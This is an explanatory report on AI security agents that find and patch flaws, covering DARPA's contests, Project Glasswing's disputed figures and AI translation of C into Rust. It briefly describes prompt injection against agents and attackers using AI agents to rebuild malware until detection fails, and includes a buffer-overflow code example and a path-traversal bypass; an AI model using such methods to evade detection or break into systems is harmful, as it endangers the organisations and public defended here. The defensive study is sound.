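# Using AI security agents to protect frontier model weights and critical infrastructure

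## What is being protected, and what an AI security agent does

Foreign states want to steal the model weights held by a small number of companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and to be able to disrupt the pumps, valves and switchgear run by thousands of utilities. AI models now do much of the skilled work of breaking into both kinds of organization. Defenders can use the same kind of model to find and repair their own weak points and watch for intruders. A model that does this work with some independence is an AI security agent.

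Model weights are files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. In December 2026 two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), that rating means the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the Financial Times report, says nothing in the report indicates that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

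Demand for these models' capabilities is easier to document. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of sending millions of requests to American models and training their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, copies a model's behaviour without taking the weights file.

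Hackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems at US water utilities in July 2026, according to Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) figures reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026).

The best public evidence on AI's role in attacks is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the developer's own investigators describe operations they shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common this is in cybercrime overall.

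### The vocabulary of a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, because other protections may stand in the way. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects a system only once it is installed. The exposure window is the time between when attackers can first exploit a flaw and when the fix is running on the system. It can be very long. The Heartbleed flaw, found in 2014, had by then been in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years and had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers, according to DARPA (2016), the US Defense Department's research agency.

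A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. It also cites a 2017 RAND study, which estimated that an average of 6.9 years passes between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it. Both figures describe a market in which finding zero-days required scarce human experts. The head of an attack-simulation team at IBM judges that AI has since cut the search for flaws from weeks to hours.

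Many intruders don't need a zero-day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that known but unpatched flaws remain among the most common ways in for attackers of every skill level. Other attackers log in with stolen credentials, meaning passwords, keys or the digital tokens that stand in for them. Still others rely on an insider, a person with legitimate access who abuses it or whom an outsider deceives or coerces.

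The first machine an intruder reaches is seldom the one they want, so they move to other machines and accounts on the same network. This is called lateral movement, and it can be quick. In one case that Anthropic investigated, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Exfiltration, the removal of stolen data from the network, usually comes last.

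An intruder at a utility may be after the industrial control system rather than data. This system, also called operational technology (OT), consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, do much of this work, such as starting a pump or opening a valve.

### Secret files and running machinery

Weights have to stay secret because a thief who gets them has the model without paying for its training, data or research (RAND, 2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief can then use the model with no restrictions or monitoring.

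Two properties of model weights help the defender. They can be kept on a few secured servers, whereas research ideas spread through code, documents and conversation. They are also large. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and copying one terabyte out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which gives defenders a chance to notice. But a commercial model has to serve customers around the clock, so its developer cannot keep the weights offline.

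A defender cannot undo the theft of model weights, because patches and password changes don't affect a copy on someone else's machines. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

A power grid or a water system has few secrets of comparable value. It needs to keep running, and its controllers need to accept commands only from authorized people and report accurate data. The July 2026 attackers changed the passwords on water controllers to lock operators out, and changed the devices' network addresses to cut them off, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Some utilities had to run by hand for a sustained period or tell customers to boil their water. Subtler interference can be worse. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks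 On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes related attacks in which intruders altered the data on operators' screens and disabled the logic behind alarms and emergency shutdowns, so that conditions could become unsafe without anyone noticing.

Such equipment is spread over many sites, and much of it is old. Owners do not always know what they have. CISA warned even well-run water utilities to look for cellular modems that an operator or supplier had installed without documenting them. A lab can concentrate its defenses on a few servers, but a utility may first have to find out which of its devices can be reached from the internet.

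Critical infrastructure can resume service after an attack. A coordinated attack on more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, and state officials said that drinking water stayed safe. CISA advises keeping verified backups of each controller's program, which operators can load to resume service. Recovery still has limits. A backup does not repair a broken pump, and the FBI recorded flooding and lost pressure. Loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

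The same defensive tool has different value at an AI lab and at a utility. An alarm that sounds a day after model weights are stolen is mainly useful to investigators, but one that sounds a day after an attack on a waterworks begins may still help operators limit the disruption. If a false alarm makes an automatic system cut off a server, a lab loses some working time, whereas a utility could suffer the very outage the system was meant to prevent.

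### What makes a program an AI security agent

An AI security agent consists of an AI model, tools, permissions and a goal. The model today is usually a large language model. Its tools might include a code editor, a test machine or a search over logs. Permissions determine what the agent can do with these tools. For example, an agent with read-only access to logs can investigate an intrusion, and it can also interrupt the intrusion if it is allowed to disable accounts. The goal might be to "find ways an outsider could take over this server". The agent works towards its goal by forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it based on the result, often repeating this many times before it involves a person.

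A chatbot may run on the same model as an AI security agent, but it answers questions, and a human must then do the testing, log search or repair.

A conventional vulnerability scanner acts on its own, but it works through patterns that people wrote beforehand. The IBM author gives an example of a flaw that this approach can miss. Some websites fetch any link a user pastes in, to show a preview. If the site does not check the link, an outsider can make the server fetch an address inside the company's own network that the outsider could not reach directly. The reply often contains no sign of this, so a scanner has no pattern to match. An agent can submit a series of chosen addresses, compare the timing and length of the replies, infer that one request reached an internal machine, and choose its next probe accordingly.

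A fixed detection rule is simpler still. It raises an alert when a file has a particular fingerprint, for example, or when a machine contacts a particular address. Such rules are fast, need little computing power and give the same answer every time, but attackers can now automate evading them. Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild any detected tool until it was no longer detected. The report concludes that capable attackers could, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders write them. A defending agent can instead check whether a machine's behaviour makes sense, because behaviour is harder to disguise than a file.

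An agent is more flexible than a rule, but it costs more to run and can reason its way to a wrong answer. Attackers can also plant instructions in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, because they lack standard quality checks. Attackers can use AI tools without meeting that standard of reliability.

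### One flaw, six tasks

A defender's work falls into six tasks: find flaws, fix them, limit access, detect intruders, respond, and recover. An invented case shows what an agent can do for each task. An engineering firm that designs pumping stations receives customers' drawings through a file-transfer server exposed to the internet. The server saves each upload under the file name the sender gives, so a name containing the characters for "go up one folder" can put a file outside the upload area, even among the programs the server runs.

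To find the flaw, the firm gives an agent the server's source code and a test copy of the server with no connection to the real network. The agent reads the upload code, identifies the handling of file names as a possible weakness, and sends a test file. The attempt fails because the server strips suspicious characters from the file name. The agent reads the stripping code, finds that it misses an encoded form of the same characters, and tries again. This time the test server saves the file among its programs and runs it. The working exploit proves to the firm's engineers that the flaw is real.

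The agent's patch makes the server work out where each file would end up and refuse anything outside the upload folder. The agent repeats its exploit with variations, then runs the software's ordinary tests, because the firm would soon remove a patch that blocked legitimate drawings. An engineer reads the change and approves it. Two of the firm's three servers have the patch by evening. A contractor hosts the third and installs updates once a month, so that server remains exposed.

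To limit access, the agent checks what an intruder could reach from the server if the patch came too late or missed something. It lists the rights of the account under which the server runs. The account still has access to the archive of all customers' drawings and a login to the machine that connects to the pumping stations, both left over from an old migration. The agent recommends removing both. The firm removes the login at once but postpones removing access to the archive because a nightly job depends on it.

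Two weeks later someone breaks into the contractor's server. Detection begins with three minor alerts among several hundred that day: a new program in an odd place, a command window that opened at three in the morning, and an account reading drawings it had never opened before. The agent triages the alerts, sorting real from false and urgent from minor. It compares the account's behaviour with previous weeks, finds the uploaded file and links the three alerts to a single intrusion.

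The agent's permissions determine how far it can go in response. The firm lets it disconnect an office server and cancel the account's credentials without asking, so it saves the logs and a copy of the machine's memory for investigators, then does both. It has to wake an engineer before acting on anything that connects to a pumping station.

Recovery is partly routine. The agent rebuilds the server from a clean copy with the patch in place, restores uploads from a backup older than the break-in, issues new credentials and reruns its exploit to confirm that it fails. It can also work out from the logs which drawings the intruder copied, but it cannot undo the theft.

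At several of these points, the defender's agent could use the source code, a test copy, the list of account rights or weeks of records of normal behaviour, which an outsider lacked. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in an interview with the university that this direct access is one of defenders' real advantages. This advantage is smaller when the software is open source or on general sale, because attackers can set up their own test copy.

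### From Mayhem to language models

Attempts to automate this work predate today's AI models. In 2013 the DARPA programme manager Mike Walker launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, which invited teams to build machines that would attack and defend software with no human help. Brumley (2018) recalls that more than 100 US entrants registered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For almost ten hours their machines worked on custom software that nobody had analysed before. Each had to find and patch flaws within seconds and look for weaknesses in its opponents' systems (DARPA, *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016). Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

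Walker called the result "clear proof of principle" that cyber defence at machine speed was possible. The organisers had built the testbed and stocked it with bugs. When DEF CON, a large hacker convention, invited Mayhem to play against human experts the next day, Walker told reporters, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem and its rivals relied on program analysis, such as running software on many generated inputs and working out mathematically which input would reach a given line of code. Language models added the ability to read code, comments and documentation much as a programmer does. In late 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. IBM calls this the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown memory-safety flaw (a bug in how a program handles its memory) in widely deployed software.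 Within a year Big Sleep had found another, which attackers already knew about, and the patch came out before they could use it.

Attackers were adopting agents in the same months. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to orchestrate its intrusions. By 2026 Anthropic was giving selected technology and finance firms its Mythos model for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

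## Finding and patching software flaws

Most AI systems that look for software flaws now follow similar steps. They map the code, identify a possible flaw, try to trigger it, confirm it, rate its severity, and write and test a patch. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest public account of how these steps fit together. They read the code of all seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

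### From suspicion to tested patch

Mapping means working out where outside data enters a program and which functions it can reach from there. A model then reads the code along those routes and lists suspected flaws, such as a function that copies a network packet into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the packet's length. Five of the seven finalists combined models with static analysis tools, which search code without running it, to build and narrow this list. Theori, which came third, used the probabilities a model attached to its own answers as a measure of confidence that took little compute.

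To trigger a suspected fault, the system needs an input that gets past every check on the way to the faulty line. The older method is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. Random changes rarely produce a valid spreadsheet or compressed text that still makes sense when decompressed. A language model can work out the expected format from the source code and write a short script that produces a valid file with the harmful part in the right place. In a laboratory rerun of the contest, Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing alone caught 30 of the 40 flaws planted in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs follow stricter rules. Together, the finalists found 14 of the 19 Java flaws that fuzzing missed.

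The system can confirm a fault without relying on the model's judgement. Engineers build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that halts the program when it misuses memory. The system then replays the input, and if the program halts, the fault is real.

A working trigger, an input that causes the reported crash, cuts false reports. A model may report a missing length check in a function because it overlooked one three files away. If that check works, no input can cause the crash, so the model cannot produce a trigger. Anyone who receives a trigger can also rerun it without trusting the sender. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), published by CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, advises giving low priority to reports without a working trigger.

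The contest provides a small test of how much triggers help. Its organisers sent the systems 13 alerts from static analysis to judge, of which 8 were genuine and 5 false. Three teams that relied mainly on matching alerts to triggers they already held gave 16 verdicts and got 14 right. Two teams that relied mainly on a model's opinion gave 26 and got 19 right. However, a team that only matched triggers had no way to call an alert false. Checking triggers can also lead a system to reject a valid one. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that replayed the input once discarded a valid trigger.

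A crash proves that a bug exists. Whether the bug is a vulnerability, and how severe, depends on who can reach it and what they would gain. A flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, is among the most severe. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so host a fake bank site that looked genuine. Crashes that need a combination of settings nobody uses are among the least severe.

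The last two steps are writing the patch and testing it. The usual automatic checks are that the program still builds, that the trigger no longer works and that the project's own tests still pass. Many bad patches pass these checks. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents working triggers for the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was a minimal tool that searches the code and writes a patch. Experts then read every patch that had passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 per cent) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46 per cent).

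The rejected patches failed in different ways. When a program looped endlessly, an agent would cap the number of passes without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours wrong along the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that freed memory, so the patched program leaked memory.

Even the more accurate contest systems got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. These systems tended to test each patch against several triggers, fuzz the patched program again or have a model review the result. All of them ran on models from 2025, and newer models presumably do better. But a test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a person who knows the program still has to read the patch.

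### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. In the final, each team's system ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from real open-source programs, including curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand so that those flaws could not have been in any model's training data.

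The scoring took maintainers' time into account. A trigger earned at most two points and a patch at most six. A bundle that correctly linked a trigger, its patch and any related alert earned up to seven points. A wrong link could lose as many, because a muddled report wastes the most effort. A submission lost up to half its value as the deadline approached, and a low share of correct submissions reduced a team's total.

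DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found). In the semifinal they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so some older accounts have lower percentages.

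The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the full competition database, count 25 flaws, 12 of which had patches.

DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as one successful submission, which could be a trigger, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle. The cost per flaw is higher because repairing one flaw takes several submissions, and seven teams were often working on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, $82,000 of it on AI models. The total comes to roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count. This is still within the range companies pay outsiders for a single bug report, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

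Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language model, so about half were fairly easy to find. Much of the contest depended on keeping a complicated system running for six days. Team Atlanta, the winner, scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, partly because its system kept working. Trail of Bits and Theori both stalled midway, probably after a Wireshark task that filled about a terabyte of disk.

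The finalists then turned to software in everyday use, with a further $1.4 million in prizes available. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.

### Big Sleep and Project Glasswing

Google's Big Sleep had already found software flaws outside a contest. IBM reports that attackers knew of the second flaw it found in SQLite, a memory-corruption bug (CVE-2025-6965), but that the patch came out before they could exploit it. Few public cases show so directly that an AI agent found a flaw in time, because defenders seldom know which flaws attackers are aware of.

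Finding such flaws has also become cheaper. The independent researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code that an attacker could reach over the network. According to IBM, all one hundred runs cost about $116 in total. Anyone with an account, including an attacker, could have done the same.

Project Glasswing is the largest effort of this kind with published numbers. Anthropic gives Mythos to selected firms and also runs its models itself on open-source code. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

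| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | Number | Share of the step above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws, all severities | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | 48% |
| Patched | 75 | 14% |

Of the 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 were rated serious. The number falls again at the next stage because there are too few people to check them. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduce each flaw by hand and reassess its severity, and 72 per cent of the serious candidates were still waiting for this review.

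Of the 1,752 candidates they had checked, 165 were false. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them, so it had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. The remaining 62 per cent were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

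Reporting also takes time, because someone has to look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. The 530 reported flaws are also not simply a subset of the 1,094, since 175 of them went to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings, and only the model had rated their severity.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the drop to 75 patches. First, its reports were recent, and by industry convention maintainers have 90 days before the details become public. Second, it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Third, Anthropic was adding to the workload of maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average.

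### What changed by November

Later counts test those explanations. For May, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* gives the number of findings that outside firms had reviewed at every severity, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) copies the totals for reports and patches. Anthropic (2026) last updated the same counts on 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
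| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic was right to expect more patches, as the share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6 per cent to 12 per cent. Even so, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports in those five months and patched about 530 more flaws, or one for every six or seven new reports. The 90-day period also explains less of the backlog than it did, because it had ended by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, about 60 per cent of those reports would still be open, not counting any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates.

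The firms more than tripled the number of findings they had reviewed, but the number awaiting review still grew from about 21,000 to about 31,600. To get around this bottleneck, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results. By then, Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who had asked for all findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

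By 2 November Anthropic's count of such direct reports had dropped to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings, and that it has stopped counting these and some that it withdrew. Maintainers had apparently been reading well over a thousand unnecessary reports.

### How far to trust the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), who had been suspicious from the start, wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but almost none had a patch. Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and attributed the belief that it was to good public relations.

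Maintainers say they are swamped, so the low patch count no longer needs a suspicious explanation. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. But on 2 November the ledger held only 7,349 entries, leaving more than 30,000 candidate flaws that nobody outside Anthropic can count or examine.

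The evidence on whether Mythos is better than other models is mixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic reported the comparison, which does not show whether Mozilla put the same effort into both searches. A Mythos scan of curl in the same spring found only one confirmed flaw, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", according to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*. But curl is among the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so there were fewer flaws left to find.

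On 9 November, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities used by attackers, published a harsher audit. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since Anthropic withholds a flaw's project and identifier from the ledger until its disclosure period ends.

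VulnCheck also asked how 94 per cent of findings could be real when the ledger marked about 1,650 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Anthropic counts a finding as real if a security firm confirms the bug, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The 94 per cent therefore measures how often the model is right when it reports a bug, and is little guide to how many new flaws worth fixing it has found.

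By Anthropic's definition, most of the duplicates are cases in which its own models found the same bug twice. VulnCheck read them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Outsiders do sometimes find a flaw first. In June, VulnCheck identified several flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

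### The people who have to fix it

curl's experience shows why a real flaw can go unpatched. Its maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, and on 5 November Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

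Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) pointed to something that needed fixing, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's outside firms confirm findings. Only five (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability. The maintainers had to investigate all 45 reports to find those five. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix. Many reports came with a suggested patch, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix.

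Bad reports used to cause the overload. Stenberg says these ended in spring 2026, and describes the present difficulty as "high volume, high quality". In the autumn, curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. The team could not ignore them because some of the flaws were real.

Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and to keep only serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the public flaws. In effect, curl has given up some security to get more help, and it is better staffed than many of the volunteer projects that other software depends on.

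Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In its May update, Anthropic also described Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and proposes patches. It traces how data moves through a program and gives each finding a confidence level, a severity and steps to reproduce it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Customers were using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, so a better model cannot explain the difference.

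Anthropic's explanation is that a company's engineers can change their own code the same afternoon, whereas an outside report has to go through private disclosure to a volunteer with other obligations. The comparison is still loose because Anthropic did not say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, how many findings customers had dismissed or whether anyone had checked the patches for the hidden errors that Zhang and colleagues found. In August the company added the newer Mythos 5 to Claude Security and launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund addresses the more serious shortage, provided the money reaches the people who review and merge patches.

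### The exposure window

Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws includes every fix that maintainers have released, but the company warns that users may not have installed them. Installing the fix for a flaw in wolfSSL could mean updating billions of separate devices.

The length of the exposure window, which closes only once the fix is running, depends on how long the maintainer takes to write the patch, how long the system's owner then takes to install it, and when attackers first have a working exploit. Counting in days from when the maintainer learns of the flaw:

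exposure window = days to write the patch + days to install it − day on which attackers have an exploit

If the result is negative, the fix arrived first and there is no window.

Two hypothetical organisations use the same software. A web company installs patches three days after release, while a water utility installs them once a year during a planned shutdown, so the average patch waits about 182 days. In one scenario, attackers already have an exploit on the day the maintainer learns of the flaw, and the patch takes two weeks to write, the average Anthropic reported. In another, attackers learn of the flaw only when the patch comes out, by comparing the old code with the new.

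| Situation | Web company | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers have an exploit from the start; patch takes 14 days | 17 days | 196 days |
| The same, but an AI agent cuts patch-writing to 1 day | 4 days | 183 days |
| Attackers learn from the patch and need 30 days to build an exploit | none | 152 days |
| The same, but AI cuts exploit-building to 1 day | 2 days | 181 days |

The agent saves each organisation 13 days in the first two rows. That cuts the web company's exposure window by three-quarters and the utility's by about 7 per cent. Nearly all of the utility's exposure comes from waiting for the shutdown, which a faster patch does not shorten.

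The last two rows concern attackers' use of AI. The web company used to finish patching before anyone could attack it. It is now exposed for two days, a gap it could close by installing patches overnight. The utility's exposure grows from five months to six. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published patch. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same. If a flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden for years, a utility that patches annually may be in more danger the week after the fix comes out than the week before.

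Like the web company, a frontier lab can get most of the benefit of faster patching for the services it writes and runs itself. It has to wait for suppliers to patch the equipment and software it buys. A utility gains more from measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes secure default settings, logins that need more than a password, and thorough logs.

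AI could also shorten the time operators take to install patches. They delay partly because they run customised equipment on which a fix is hard to test, and a bad fix can stop the plant. The contest finalists had to build tools that check whether a patch breaks anything, and DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, told Cybersecurity Dive that much of the conversation with infrastructure organisations is about that ability. Uptake has been slow because some firms don't see how the systems would work in their plants, some think their own security staff are enough, and others can't get permission. Theori said it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

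## Rewriting, proving and replacing vulnerable software

A utility that installs patches once a year gains little when AI finds flaws faster, because each flaw still needs its own fix. Developers can instead make whole kinds of flaws impossible by rewriting old code in a programming language that rules out certain mistakes, or by proving mathematically that a program does only what it should. Both methods used to be too expensive for most software, but AI is making them cheaper.

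### How a program overruns its memory

Much of the software in operating systems, network equipment and industrial devices is in C or C++. These languages leave it to the programmer to keep each piece of data within the memory set aside for it. Roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows exploit a failure to do so, according to Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. Dan Wallach manages DARPA's research on the problem. These lines, adapted from an example in Wallach's talk, check a password before opening a valve:

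```c
char typed[8];            // room for 8 characters
int allowed = 0;          // 0 means no
strcpy(typed, input);     // copy whatever the user sent
if (strcmp(typed, "pump-42") == 0) allowed = 1;
if (allowed) open_valve();
```

The copy command on the third line copies the whole input, even if it doesn't fit. If "allowed" sits directly after "typed" in memory and an attacker sends the letter A twelve times, the first eight fill "typed" and the other four overwrite "allowed". The password is wrong, so the program never sets "allowed" to 1. But C treats any nonzero number as true, so the valve opens. In a real program, a longer input can overwrite the address of the next instruction, letting the attacker run their own code.

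Rust, a newer language, prevents this. It stores the length of each piece of text along with the text, and the program makes room for the whole input, so the twelve letters are just a wrong password. If a Rust program tries to write past the end of a fixed-size block, it stops rather than overwriting other memory. The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, another common source of C vulnerabilities. Programmers can turn off some of these protections inside a block marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as calling old C code.

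Many flaws have nothing to do with memory. The file-name flaw in the engineering firm's file-transfer server would survive a move to Rust, because the server saved the file in the wrong folder without making any memory error. A Rust program can also halt when it receives a value its programmer did not plan for. Wallach traces a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, to a mistake of this kind. For a server guarding model weights, halting is much better than giving an intruder control, but at a water plant the halt itself may cause damage.

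### Translating old code with AI

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. An older tool, c2rust, translates C mechanically for almost nothing, but the "unsafe" Rust it produces keeps the C program's structure and flaws. Language models can write Rust more as a programmer would. When Wallach gave Google's Gemini a password checker like the one above, it produced a correct version that also handled a missing password.

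For larger programs, which need a more structured approach, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe a tool for translating C into Rust that they built at Intel, in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*. Ordinary software first works out which parts of the C program depend on which. Starting with the parts that depend on nothing else, it gives the model one function or data structure at a time, along with the relevant Rust written so far and examples of how the C program uses that part later. A line at the top of each Rust file forbids "unsafe" code. If the compiler rejects the result, the tool asks the model again. The model also writes a thin wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust, so the program still runs when it is only partly translated and the tool can test it after every step. The wrappers need "unsafe" code, but they are removed once no C code is left to call them.

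Arvinte and Cornelius tried this on the command-line program of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. The tool turned 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust in about 4,600 pieces, at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total and two cents a line. No piece failed to compile more than four times in a row.

They had left the existing tests out on purpose, to see how hard the result would be to repair. The code compiled, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. One cause was a check that compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents, which is memory-safe but always gives the wrong answer. The model had also left some file-handling functions empty. A developer working with an AI agent fixed these faults in eight hours for $6.50 in model fees, and the command then gave exactly the right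 output on Git's own code. Other commands ran without crashing, which is much weaker evidence that they work correctly.

### Checking that the new program behaves like the old one

Wallach argues that showing that two programs are equivalent is harder than translating one into the other. Old programs often lack good tests, and nobody wrote down everything they do, so the old code may be the only full description of what the program does.

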